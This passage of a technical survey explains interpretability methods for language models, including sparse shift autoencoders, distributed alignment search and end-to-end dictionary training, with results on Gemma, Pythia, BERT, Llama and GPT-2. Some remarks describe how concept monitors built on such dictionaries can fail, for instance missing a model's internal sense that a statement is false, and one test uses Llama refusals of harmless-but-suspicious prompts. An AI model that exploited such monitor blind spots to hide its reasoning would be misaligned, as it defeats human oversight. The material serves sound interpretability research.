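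where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries, so $\beta$ limits the average number of concepts that may change within a pair. The count has no useful gradient, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead. They also keep each decoder column at length 1, since otherwise the network could satisfy the limit by shrinking its codes and enlarging the columns. To choose $\beta$ without labels, they train copies from several random starts and prefer settings under which the copies agree.

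### What the sparsity limit adds

Without the limit, Joshi and colleagues prove only that the decoder equals $A_VL$ for some invertible matrix $L$. This is recovery up to an arbitrary linear map, and it is not enough for steering. The $k$-th learned direction is then

$$A_VLe_k=\sum_j L_{jk}\,a_j ,$$

where $e_k$ selects column $k$ and $a_j$ is the direction of concept $j$. Each learned direction can therefore change every concept in $V$. For example, let the two concepts be language and gender, and let

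$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This decoder can rebuild every difference perfectly, but adding its first column moves a text towards French by 1 and towards the feminine by 0.5. Separating the two concepts would require labelled pairs that each change only one concept.

The sparsity limit rules this decoder out. A pair that differs only in language, with shift $(1,0)$, needs the codes $(1.33,-0.67)$, which is two active entries where the true directions need one. Joshi and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes, the decoder must recover the true directions, up to their order and scale. The proof needs these conditions:

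- Activations depend linearly on concepts.
- The directions of the concepts in $V$ are linearly independent, so $V$ cannot contain more concepts than the activation has entries.
- The shifts in the data span all the dimensions of $V$.
- For any two concepts in $V$, some pairs change the first and keep the second, and others do the reverse.
- The sizes of the shifts vary continuously.

The fourth condition, like the theorem on unannotated image pairs, excludes a proxy that always changes with the target. It is also easy to break by accident, because a researcher writing pairs for one target would normally change that target in every pair, leaving no pair that changes the proxy alone. In the earlier example, a third of the pairs also change the proxy. The other two thirds change only the target, so the method can recover the target's direction. But the second column could be the proxy plus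 any amount of the target, and every such choice is equally sparse. The target's coordinate would then change when only the proxy changes, making it an unreliable monitor.

The last condition is a problem for yes-or-no concepts, whose shifts always have about the same size. Suppose a third of the pairs change only language, a third change only gender and a third change both, always by 1. The true directions need $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot2=\tfrac43$ active entries on average. If a column for "both" replaces the gender column, pairs that change both need one entry and pairs that change only gender need two. The average is still $\tfrac43$, so counting active entries cannot distinguish the true directions from these.

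Joshi and colleagues built a data set with these proportions. All four printed pairs that change both language and gender, such as "Hen" and "Coq", match a feminine English word with a masculine French one, so they lie along the same mixed direction. The sum of absolute values is lower for the true columns here if they are perpendicular (1.33 against 1.61), but the theorem covers only the count.

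### Tests on Gemma and Pythia

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, using the last token's activation after the final layer. Four data sets each contain roughly 100 to 200 word pairs. The other four use longer texts: questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), prompts for sycophancy and refusal, and short biographies labelled with gender and profession (Bias in Bios).

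The score in the table is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and concept labels, matched one to one, so a perfect score is 1. "Dictionary" is the best of four sparse autoencoders, including one that others had trained on large general datasets. "Probe" is a linear probe trained with labels.

| Pairs | Gemma: sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma: dictionary | Gemma: probe | Pythia: sparse shift autoencoder | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: probe |
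|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| English–French or English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
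| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The sparse shift autoencoder beats the dictionaries by a large margin only on the two correlated language changes on Gemma, and on Pythia that margin shrinks to 0.01. Three of the data sets (English–French, gender and TruthfulQA) contain a single changing concept, so they do not test whether the method can separate concepts. A probe that used labels did much better on sycophancy and the biographies.

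The theorem also assumes that the number of changing concepts is known. When Joshi and colleagues gave the network exactly that many coordinates, scores were between 0.93 and 0.99. With extra coordinates, scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.76 but steering became more accurate, so a higher score does not always mean better steering.

Steering was measured by the cosine between a learned direction and the true difference in held-out pairs that change one concept. The sparse shift autoencoder did best, especially on the two data sets with two concepts. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations also worked on household objects, where the dictionaries did no better than simple baselines.

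In a test on generated text, they picked the decoder column most correlated with gender labels from a model trained on the biographies. They added this column to Gemma's final layer and counted gendered pronouns. The column produced feminine pronouns at lower strengths than a feature from the general dictionary did. In the printed continuations of "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the CEO leaves in nine of the 12 steered samples and none of the three unsteered ones, a change the pronoun count does not measure. The cause may be grammatical, since "announced her" leads easily to "resignation". A vector that only made "she" and "her" more likely as the next word could produce these results, so the pronoun count cannot show that the column represents a person's gender.

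Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs of texts drawn at random from a collection would also work, but they tested the method on ready-made contrasting pairs. Random pairs would probably differ in many more concepts, possibly more than the number of entries in the activation.

### Swapping a concept and checking the output

The methods so far use differences between activations, whether or not the model relies on them. Distributed alignment search adds information about behaviour, because each pair comes with the output the model should give after a swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, train it as follows:

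1. State how the target should affect the output. For example, the number of the subject decides between "is" and "are".
2. Choose a base text, such as "The key to the cabinets", and a source text, such as "The dogs in the garden".
3. Work out the right output for the base text if it took the target's value from the source and kept everything else. Here it is "are".
4. Run the model on both texts and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at one layer.
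5. Replace the part of $h_b$ that lies in a chosen subspace by the same part of $h_s$, and let the model finish.
6. Adjust the subspace until the output matches the label. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If the rows of $R_k$ are the $k$ perpendicular directions that span the subspace, the swap in step 5 is

$$h'=h_b+R_k^{\top}R_k\,(h_s-h_b).$$

The two texts can differ in every word, because the label determines which difference the swap must transfer. If the subspace held a proxy, such as the number of the last noun, a model with correct grammar would still answer "is" after the swap, and the pair would count as a failure. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the right output.

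Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the subspace need not line up with neurons. The network gets two inputs of 0 or 1 and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the input vector by 20 degrees to get two neurons, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. Replacing the first input of the base $(0,1)$ with that of the source $(1,1)$ should give "true", but swapping the first neuron instead gives $0.60+0.94-1.8=-0.26$, which is "false". If we rotate the neurons back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again after it, the result is $+0.08$, which is "true".

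The researcher has to supply the hypothesis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) groups the method with others that first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that gives each variable of the algorithm its own subspace and uses a leftover subspace for activity that should not affect the output. The researcher also chooses $k$ by hand, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

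In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The best subspaces for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. The best method restricted to neurons reached 0.73, and chance is about 0.5.

The second experiment used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The second sentence replaces one word of the first with a more general or more specific one, such as "taxi" with "car". The target was whether the original word entails its replacement. A subspace in layer 9 again reached 1.00, which looks like a perfect representation of entailment.

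Geiger and colleagues then searched this subspace for the identities of the two words and could split it into them with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words there, apparently without yet computing their relation. Swapping both words always requires the same output as swapping their relation, so output labels could not have distinguished the two swaps. The same check on the equality network reached only chance accuracy (0.51), so that network did represent equality itself.

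These accuracies were measured on the training pairs and are the best of three runs. The search also had some success in networks with random weights when the layer was far larger than the input, which is one way a successful swap can be misleading.

### Using behaviour without naming the concepts

A researcher may know which behaviour needs explaining but not which concepts cause it. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this case. It requires only inputs grouped into classes by the model's behaviour, without labels for concepts or a hypothesis about how they produce the output.

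In the running example, a model reads a biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It answers "yes" for high-income occupations and "no" for low-income ones. For middle-income occupations, it says "yes" more often for men. Grouping the texts by the probability of "yes" gives four classes: high income, middle-income men, middle-income women and low income. The two middle-income classes differ only in gender, so the method can use them to isolate gender.

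The central assumption is that every concept separates some two classes by itself. Changing it can move an example from one class to the other, and changing any other single concept cannot. The method compresses the activation into a few coordinates $\hat z$ and trains them on two tasks. The coordinates must predict the class through a linear layer, which by itself recovers the concepts only up to a linear map. Then, for two classes $k$ and $l$, training samples texts from both and minimises

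$$\min_{i,j}\ \big\|\hat z_{l,j}-\hat z_{k,i}-\hat\delta_{kl}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat\delta_{kl}$ may be non-zero in only one coordinate. The minimum over $i$ and $j$ picks the two texts that come closest to differing in a single coordinate. In effect, the method looks for counterfactual pairs among existing texts, so nobody has to write them. Goyal and colleagues prove that under their assumptions this recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

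They tested it on 20,000 biographies with gender and income level as the true concepts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the coordinates scored 0.86 on the disentanglement measure used for Ada-GVAE, compared with 0.05 without the pairing term. The two features of an ordinary dictionary that best predicted the behaviour reached at most 0.49 in dictionaries with about 32,000 features and 0.66 in those with about 128,000. The researchers simulated the behaviour from the two concepts, so their assumption held by construction. They also tuned the network's size on the disentanglement score, which requires concept labels.

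A second test used Llama's real refusals of harmful, harmless and harmless-but-suspicious prompts. The prompt types aligned with the two learned coordinates, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. There were no ground-truth concepts to compare the coordinates with.

The two behavioural methods suit different questions. Distributed alignment search tests a concept that the researcher has named, but it requires the correct output for every swap. Goyal and colleagues' method finds whatever separates the behaviour classes, so the researcher chooses the behaviour but not the concept. Neither method can find a concept that has no effect on the output.

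### Checking a set of pairs

A researcher can find many accidental differences before computing any activations, and the remaining checks need only a few extra pairs.

1. **Measure what else differs.** For each pair, compute the change in length, in the counts of common words and in tone, with its sign. An average far from zero points to a proxy. A simple classifier can look for the less obvious ones: give it only such surface measurements and have it guess which text of each pair has more of the target. If it does well, the pairs contain a shortcut.

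2. **Balance the changes.** Add edits in which the target increases while the proxy decreases. Reversing the order of existing pairs does not help, because it flips both changes. The sentences that Geiger and colleagues used for BERT are a good model. A more general word makes the second sentence follow from the first, but negation reverses this, and about half of the examples contain a negation. Whether the new word is more general therefore doesn't reveal the answer.

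3. **Vary the templates.** Compute the mean difference for each template separately and compare the directions. If each template adds its own shift, as large as the target's and perpendicular to all others, one template gives a cosine of 0.71 with the target, four give 0.89 and nine give 0.95. A proxy that all templates share will not average out, so it helps to combine templates with human edits and model rewrites.

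4. **Add pairs that change the suspected proxy alone.** For length, this could mean adding a neutral phrase to one text. The mean difference of these pairs estimates $q$. If a fraction $p$ of the original pairs also changed the proxy by the same amount, then $d-pq=t$, whether or not the two directions are perpendicular. In a sparse shift autoencoder, the new pairs supply the missing case in which the proxy changes and the target does not. In distributed alignment search, the researcher uses them as base and source, with the original output as the label.

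5. **Repeat the measurements on the enlarged set.** The neutral phrase may bring in a proxy of its own, such as a word that appears in all the new texts.

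## Training a dictionary on its effect on the model's output

Good counterfactual pairs take work to create, but the model produces predictions for any text. An end-to-end dictionary learns to preserve those predictions instead of the activations, so it favours features that influence the output. These features may not include the target concept.

### Why reconstruction can keep the wrong feature

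Suppose an activation has two entries, $x_1=10u$ and $x_2=v$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's output is

$$y=0.01\,x_1+5\,x_2 .$$

A dictionary with room for one feature must drop either $x_1$ or $x_2$. Dropping $x_1$ adds 100 to the squared reconstruction error and dropping $x_2$ adds 1, so training on reconstruction keeps $x_1$. This preserves 99 per cent of the activation's variance but only 0.04 per cent of the output's, because $x_1$ contributes $0.1u$ to the output, with a variance of 0.01, while $x_2$ contributes $5v$, with a variance of 25. Training on the output would therefore keep $x_2$.

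The change of objective helps a researcher looking for $v$ but hurts one looking for $u$.

Real models also react unevenly to changes in their activations. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random changes to activations in GPT-2 and measured how much its predictions worsened. The size of a change was only weakly correlated with its effect, and changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude depending on their direction. Squared reconstruction error, however, treats all changes of the same size alike.

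### Three losses

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to train a dictionary. Let $a^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$, $\hat a^{(l)}$ the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and $\mathbf c$ the feature strengths. The ordinary loss, called the local loss, adds the sparsity penalty $\phi\|\mathbf c\|_1$ to the squared error of $\hat a^{(l)}$.

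For the end-to-end loss, they put the reconstruction in place of the activation and run the remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed. This gives a new probability $\hat y$ for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training compares these probabilities with the original ones, $y$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\|\mathbf c\|_1$$

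This loss contains no term for the activation itself, so the dictionary can change the activation freely as long as the output stays the same. In the example above, a single feature of strength $y$ can reproduce the output exactly. The dictionary could set the first entry to zero and the second to $y/5$. It could also set the first entry to $100y=10u+500v$ and the second to zero, since $0.01\times100y=y$. Both reconstructions have zero output error, but the second reconstruction raises the first entry's variance from 100 to 250,100.

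In a deep network, such a reconstruction could reach the right prediction through computations that the model doesn't normally use. The third loss discourages this by also comparing the activations at all later layers with the original ones:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\phi\|\mathbf c\|_1+\frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta_l$ sets the weight of the comparison. The sum leaves out layer $l$ itself, so the dictionary can still drop anything that has no effect on later layers.

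### What the losses did in GPT-2

Braun and colleagues trained the dictionaries on about 400 million tokens of web text, using GPT-2 small. Each dictionary started with 46,080 features for activations with 768 entries. The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 that increase the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it was 3.139 without a dictionary.

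| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The local dictionary needed about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end one to reach the same quality of prediction. With about 40 active features each, the local dictionary raised the loss by 0.228 and the end-to-end one by 0.099. Giving the local dictionary more entries or twice as much text hardly helped. Across the tested layers, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

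The plain end-to-end dictionary altered the later activations. Its reconstruction error was much larger than the local dictionary's at every later layer, even though the predictions were about equally good. Part of the difference was in length. At layer 6, excluding each text's first token, the end-to-end dictionary's reconstructions averaged 31 per cent of the original length, compared with 92 per cent for the local dictionary. GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so shortening them does little harm. Correcting for scale reduced the differences but did not change the overall pattern. The dictionary trained with the downstream term had errors in later layers close to those of the local dictionary.

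Two plain end-to-end dictionaries trained from different random seeds learned quite different features, as one would expect if many sets of features produce the same output. A researcher who finds the target in one such dictionary can't assume that a second run would contain it. Local dictionaries, and those with the downstream term, learned similar features from different seeds.

Output training also made some features less specific. The local dictionary had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "directed by". In the dictionary trained with the downstream term, the features for "by" and "from" were active in a broad range of contexts. Broad features save dictionary entries if the model treats the phrases alike, but a researcher looking for film credits may find the narrow "directed by" feature more useful.

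### Does this only optimise the test?

Researchers were already judging dictionaries by how well a model predicts when it runs on their reconstructions, and end-to-end training optimises nearly the same quantity. One objection is based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. On this view, performance is the goal itself, so training should aim at it directly.

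The reply is a good defence of the objective for someone who wants to explain predictions, but it does not show that the model uses these features. The altered activations are a case where the score was good for another reason. Once training has optimised the predictions, evidence about the features has to come from other tests.

Braun and colleagues ran one such test by having language models describe features and predict their activity. At similar numbers of active features, the dictionary with the downstream term scored about as well as the local one. At similar prediction loss, it scored higher in layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference in layer 10.

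*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports a less favourable result. The study added the directions of features that were inactive in a passage to the activations at layer 6 and measured how much the predictions changed. Plain end-to-end features changed the predictions least. When the added vector was short, local features also changed them more than features trained with the downstream term did, but this gap narrowed as the vector got longer.

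Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They suggest that end-to-end features are spread too evenly over activation space, since GPT-2 is less sensitive to evenly spread random directions than to ones that follow the spread of real activations. They also warn that comparing dictionaries with the same number of active features may be unfair, because end-to-end dictionaries then preserve more of the model's predictions. End-to-end training also favors features that the model's output depends on in texts where they are active, while Lee and Heimersheim tested features by adding them where they were absent. A feature can therefore be important where it is active and still be a poor steering direction.

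*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) separately measures how well sparse features preserve the output and how much the output changes when the most active features are deleted. For an end-to-end dictionary, only the second measurement would go beyond the training objective.

### Using gradients to choose features

A dictionary can also take account of the output while still training on reconstruction. Olmo and colleagues change how a TopK dictionary picks its $k$ active features. Instead of the largest strengths $z_i$, their version goes by the largest values of

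$$z_i+\beta z_i\,\big|\mathbf f_i^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal L(x)\big| ,$$

where $\mathbf f_i$ is the feature's direction and $\nabla_x\mathcal L(x)$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, which points in the direction of activation space where the loss rises fastest. The second term estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were switched off. The chosen features keep their ordinary strengths $z_i$ in the reconstruction.

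In the two-entry example, we can use the output's gradient, which is 0.01 for the first entry and 5 for the second. With $u=v=1$, the first feature scores $10+0.1\beta$ and the second $1+5\beta$, so the dictionary picks the second once $\beta$ exceeds 1.84. Olmo and colleagues used $\beta=100{,}000$ for GPT-2. The gradients along their features averaged roughly 0.000025, so this made the second term about two and a half times the first. Larger values of $\beta$ worsened both the reconstruction and the predictions, so the score still has to give some weight to the feature's strength.

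At layer 7, this dictionary preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly better than an ordinary TopK dictionary. It also had fewer dead features, meaning features that are never active. With 32 active features per token, 34 per cent of its features were dead, compared with 43 per cent for TopK and 29 per cent for an end-to-end dictionary.

The gains in steering were larger. For each feature, Olmo and colleagues listed the tokens whose output weights align most strongly with the feature's direction. Adding the directions of gradient-weighted features to activations raised the probability of these tokens over five times as much, on average, as with TopK features, and raised other tokens less. The strongest features of the two dictionaries were about equally strong, but the gradient-weighted dictionary had a higher average because fewer of its features had no effect on their tokens.

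This test favours features that promote a fixed set of words. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the advantage extends to broader concepts such as politeness. They also point out that a model may ignore small changes to an activation and respond to larger ones. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it could miss a feature that affects the output only when the change is large.

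### Cheaper output training since 2025

End-to-end training is expensive because every step runs the language model with and without the dictionary and then computes gradients through it. Local training can reuse stored activations. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained dictionaries on reconstruction for 475 million tokens and added the output only for the last 25 million, or 5 per cent of the total. The loss in this last stage is

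$$L=\tfrac12\Big(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}} ,$$

where Karvonen recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant during the training step. If the reconstruction error is 2 and the divergence 0.004, then $\alpha$ is 500 and both terms equal 2. Without this balancing, the reconstruction error would swamp the divergence, because it was 50 to 1,000 times as large.

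Karvonen compared the short stage with using both terms throughout training. Unlike Braun and colleagues' versions of end-to-end training, this one keeps the reconstruction error at the dictionary's own layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the short stage did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active features and took about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on reconstruction alone matched full output training.

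Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the dictionary unchanged and adjusted the language model. They added a correction $AB$ to each weight matrix $W_0$ and trained only $A$ and $B$, to bring the model's predictions with the dictionary inserted closer to its original predictions. $A$ has few columns and $B$ has few rows, so there are few numbers to train. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 64 has 256,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

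Training this way on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss that the dictionaries had added. Chen and colleagues' method reached a given prediction loss 3 to 20 times as fast as end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B and 2 to 10 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, though on Llama end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss. The method also helps when a researcher inserts several dictionaries to trace how features in one layer affect those in another. With seven dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

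Neither shortcut is likely to help much with a concept missing from the dictionary. Chen and colleagues' method leaves the dictionary unchanged, so it can't add the concept, and it slightly alters the model under study. Karvonen's short stage does change the dictionary, but a rank-2 correction to the dictionary's weights gave more than half of the stage's benefit, and further adjustments after the stage added little. Karvonen concludes that reconstruction training leaves a common error that several methods can easily correct. If so, the last 5 per cent of training mostly repairs features that the dictionary already has.

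### Influence and match to a target

Karvonen's comparison also included tests on named concepts from the SAEBench benchmark. One test measures whether deleting the features associated with a concept makes a probe for that concept fail while other probes keep working. Another measures whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others, such as its language. The dictionaries trained throughout on their effect on the model's output scored notably lower on several of these tests than those trained on reconstruction, even though the prediction losses were similar.

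Karvonen suspects that the order of the text may cause the gap, because output training needs whole passages and can't shuffle tokens from different texts. But the reconstruction-trained dictionaries in this comparison received the same text in the same order, so order alone would not explain the gap. Karvonen also raises the possibility that the model's variables are more entangled than the concepts in the tests. In that case, the end-to-end features would describe the model more accurately but match the tested concepts less well.

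The short output stage had mixed effects on SAEBench. TopK dictionaries got better at the deletion test and worse at changing single facts about cities. Dictionaries with a sparsity penalty got better at changing single facts and worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. A lower prediction loss therefore doesn't imply that the dictionary represents the target more cleanly.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that editing a single feature does not necessarily change the output much, even if the feature's activity strongly predicts that output. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared features chosen at the target word with features chosen just before it. The features chosen before the word were worse at detecting the target in all ten models tested, and were better for changing the output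 in only some of them.

A feature with a large effect may not have the same effect every time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) group the features of ordinary dictionaries by how deleting each one changes the model's output. They run Gemma-2-2B on the dictionary's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and record the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. They repeat this over many texts, which gives one change per text for each feature.

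A first measure of the cloud is the average cosine between pairs of changes. It is 1 if the feature always pushes the scores in the same direction. If the feature pushes them one way in five texts and exactly the opposite way in five others, the average is −0.11, although all ten changes lie on one line. Hoang and colleagues therefore also test whether the changes lie on one line, form a few clusters or span a space of few dimensions. They call a cloud diffuse if it fits none of these patterns.

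Few features pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Features selected for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, usually spread over several directions. Features selected for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had diffuse effects. This makes sense for copying, because the word to promote changes with the prompt.

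Diffuse effects can still be large. In one task, the model had to find a pair of trigger words in a prompt and give the label that earlier examples had attached to them. Deleting nine features of a TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while deleting nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Training with an output loss should therefore favour keeping such features, but a researcher would probably fail to name them from the words they promote, the method used in Olmo and colleagues' steering test.

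### Narrowing the signal to a task

Under reconstruction, an entry for a concept of frequency $p_i$ and size $a_i$ gains $p_i(a_i^2-\lambda)$, as calculated earlier. If the output depends on the concept with strength $g_i$, and its error is squared, the gain becomes

$$p_i\,(g_i^2a_i^2-\lambda) .$$

Real models are not linear, so this is only a guide. It shows that frequency matters as much as before. Let $\lambda=0.5$, and suppose the target occurs once in 10,000 tokens with $g^2a^2=25$. A dictionary entry for the target gains 0.00245. An entry for a punctuation feature that occurs once in 10 tokens with $g^2a^2=1$ gains 0.05, about twenty times as much. Output training on general text would therefore still favour the punctuation feature.

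Training on text in which the target is common raises $p_i$, whereas a narrower loss changes $g_i$. If the target is whether the subject of a sentence is singular, the researcher could train only on the difference between the model's scores for "is" and "are". Topic and style may affect many other words, but their $g_i$ would be close to zero unless they also affect the choice between "is" and "are".

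A narrow loss rewards a dictionary for capturing everything that influences the answer, including proxies. In the biography example from Goyal and colleagues, the model's prediction of whether someone earns a six-figure salary depends on both income level and gender, so training a dictionary on that prediction favors keeping both.

The dictionary can also learn the answer instead of its causes if the loss measures too few outputs. In the two-entry example, the feature that reproduced the output exactly had strength $0.01x_1+5x_2$, which is the output itself. If the chosen layer already encodes the answer "yes" or "no", one feature for "yes" may be enough to reproduce the model's output. With a second question that depends on gender but not income, such as which pronoun comes next, a feature for the salary answer is no longer enough.

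### Concepts the model does not express

If a concept has no influence on the output, $g_i$ is zero. A dictionary entry for it would add a penalty of $p_i\lambda$ with no gain, so training drops the entry no matter how large the concept is in the activations.

Braun and colleagues found a direction in layer 10 that shows how this happens. It nearly matches the direction of the huge activations at the first token, but activations at other positions also vary along it. At those positions, the local dictionary reproduced the values along this direction faithfully, while the correlation between original and reconstructed values was only 0.262 for the dictionary trained with the downstream term. Of the 30 directions with the most variance, this one affected the model's predictions least when its values were replaced with ones from other texts. The local dictionary had a cluster of 593 features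 pointing away from this direction, and the other dictionary had two features in the same region.

The omission was useful here because it freed entries for directions that matter more, but a dictionary trained this way could also omit a target concept. For example, a model trained on web text may represent whether a statement is false and still continue it as its author would. If that representation hardly affects the model's predictions, an end-to-end dictionary is likely to omit it, and a monitor built on that dictionary would miss it when the model later uses it.

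A concept can disappear even when it has some influence on the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network trained to store 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature's error counting 10 per cent less than the previous one's. The network represented the first 22 features well and dropped the last ten entirely, even though the most important of those ten had about a tenth of the first feature's weight. This shows that weighting errors by importance can produce a sharp cut-off, although the toy network was not a dictionary trained on output.

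The downstream term offers some protection because it also rewards features that affect later activations without changing the prediction. The amount of protection depends on the term's weight, which Braun and colleagues set to 2.5 in layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 in layer 10, where the direction was lost.

A researcher can also make the model express the concept. For truth, the researcher could end each passage with a question about whether its main claim is correct, and train the dictionary on the model's answer. The answer depends on the model's activations for the passage, so a dictionary that dropped truth from those activations would now raise the loss. This works only if the model's answers depend on the concept.

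## Training a dictionary on text from the domain of interest

A dictionary trained on general text may have no entry for a concept that is rare in that text. The researcher can add entries or train on text in which the concept is more common. Training on such text takes much less compute, but it lets the researcher target only a domain, not a specific concept.

### Why narrowing the text is cheaper than widening the dictionary

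Suppose all concepts have the same size and the $i$-th most common one occurs in a fraction $0.1/i$ of tokens, which is roughly how word frequencies fall off. In the idealised case described earlier, a dictionary with $N$ entries covers the $N$ most common concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens is the millionth most common, so the dictionary needs a million entries to cover it. Now suppose the concept occurs only in a domain that makes up 0.1 per cent of the text. Training on that domain alone raises the concept's frequency to once in 10,000 tokens. If the domain's concepts follow the same rule, the concept ranks 1,000th, and the dictionary needs only 1,000 entries.

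In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*). *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites the same work's estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features.

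Widening the dictionary may also bring diminishing returns. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that the tokens that larger dictionaries reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that smaller dictionaries do. A linear map from the activation could predict about half of the reconstruction error, which suggests that the dictionaries were missing whole groups of directions. In the middle layers studied, with the number of active features held fixed, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. If that trend continues, extra entries can reduce only the predictable part.

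### From a seed set to a specialised dictionary

Muhamed and colleagues introduced specialised sparse autoencoders and gave a recipe for training them:

1. **Collect a seed set.** This is a small sample of text about the concept or from its domain. The researcher doesn't label individual tokens.
2. **Retrieve similar text.** The seed set serves as a query to a large general collection, ideally the one on which the language model was trained. Keyword retrieval (the BM25 formula) ranks passages by the words they share with the seed set and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network, Contriever, to turn each passage into a vector, and ranks passages by their cosine with the seed text.
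3. **Fine-tune a general dictionary.** Training starts from a dictionary that already covers general text and continues on the retrieved passages, with the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty.
4. **Tilt the loss, if rare concepts matter most.** A tilted loss gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst.

A further option in step 2 is to rerank the retrieved passages by how much they would help the dictionary. If $z$ is a passage, $z'$ the seed set and $L$ the dictionary's loss, the score is

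$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z') .$$

A passage's score is positive if a small training step on the passage would also lower the loss on the seed set. Calculating gradients for a whole collection takes a lot of compute, so Muhamed and colleagues first use keyword or dense retrieval to cut the collection to 1 per cent of its size.

### The physics experiment

Muhamed and colleagues tested the recipe on Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12. Their seed set was 9,200 tokens of physics papers, fewer than the number of features in the dictionary, so fine-tuning on it alone would risk memorisation. They expanded it about 1,500-fold, to 13.9 million tokens, by retrieving text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

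The comparison measured how well each dictionary preserved the model's predictions when all used the same number of active features. The test sets were 4.8 million tokens of physics papers and 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions. The second set was meant to show whether a dictionary had learned physics or only the format of papers.

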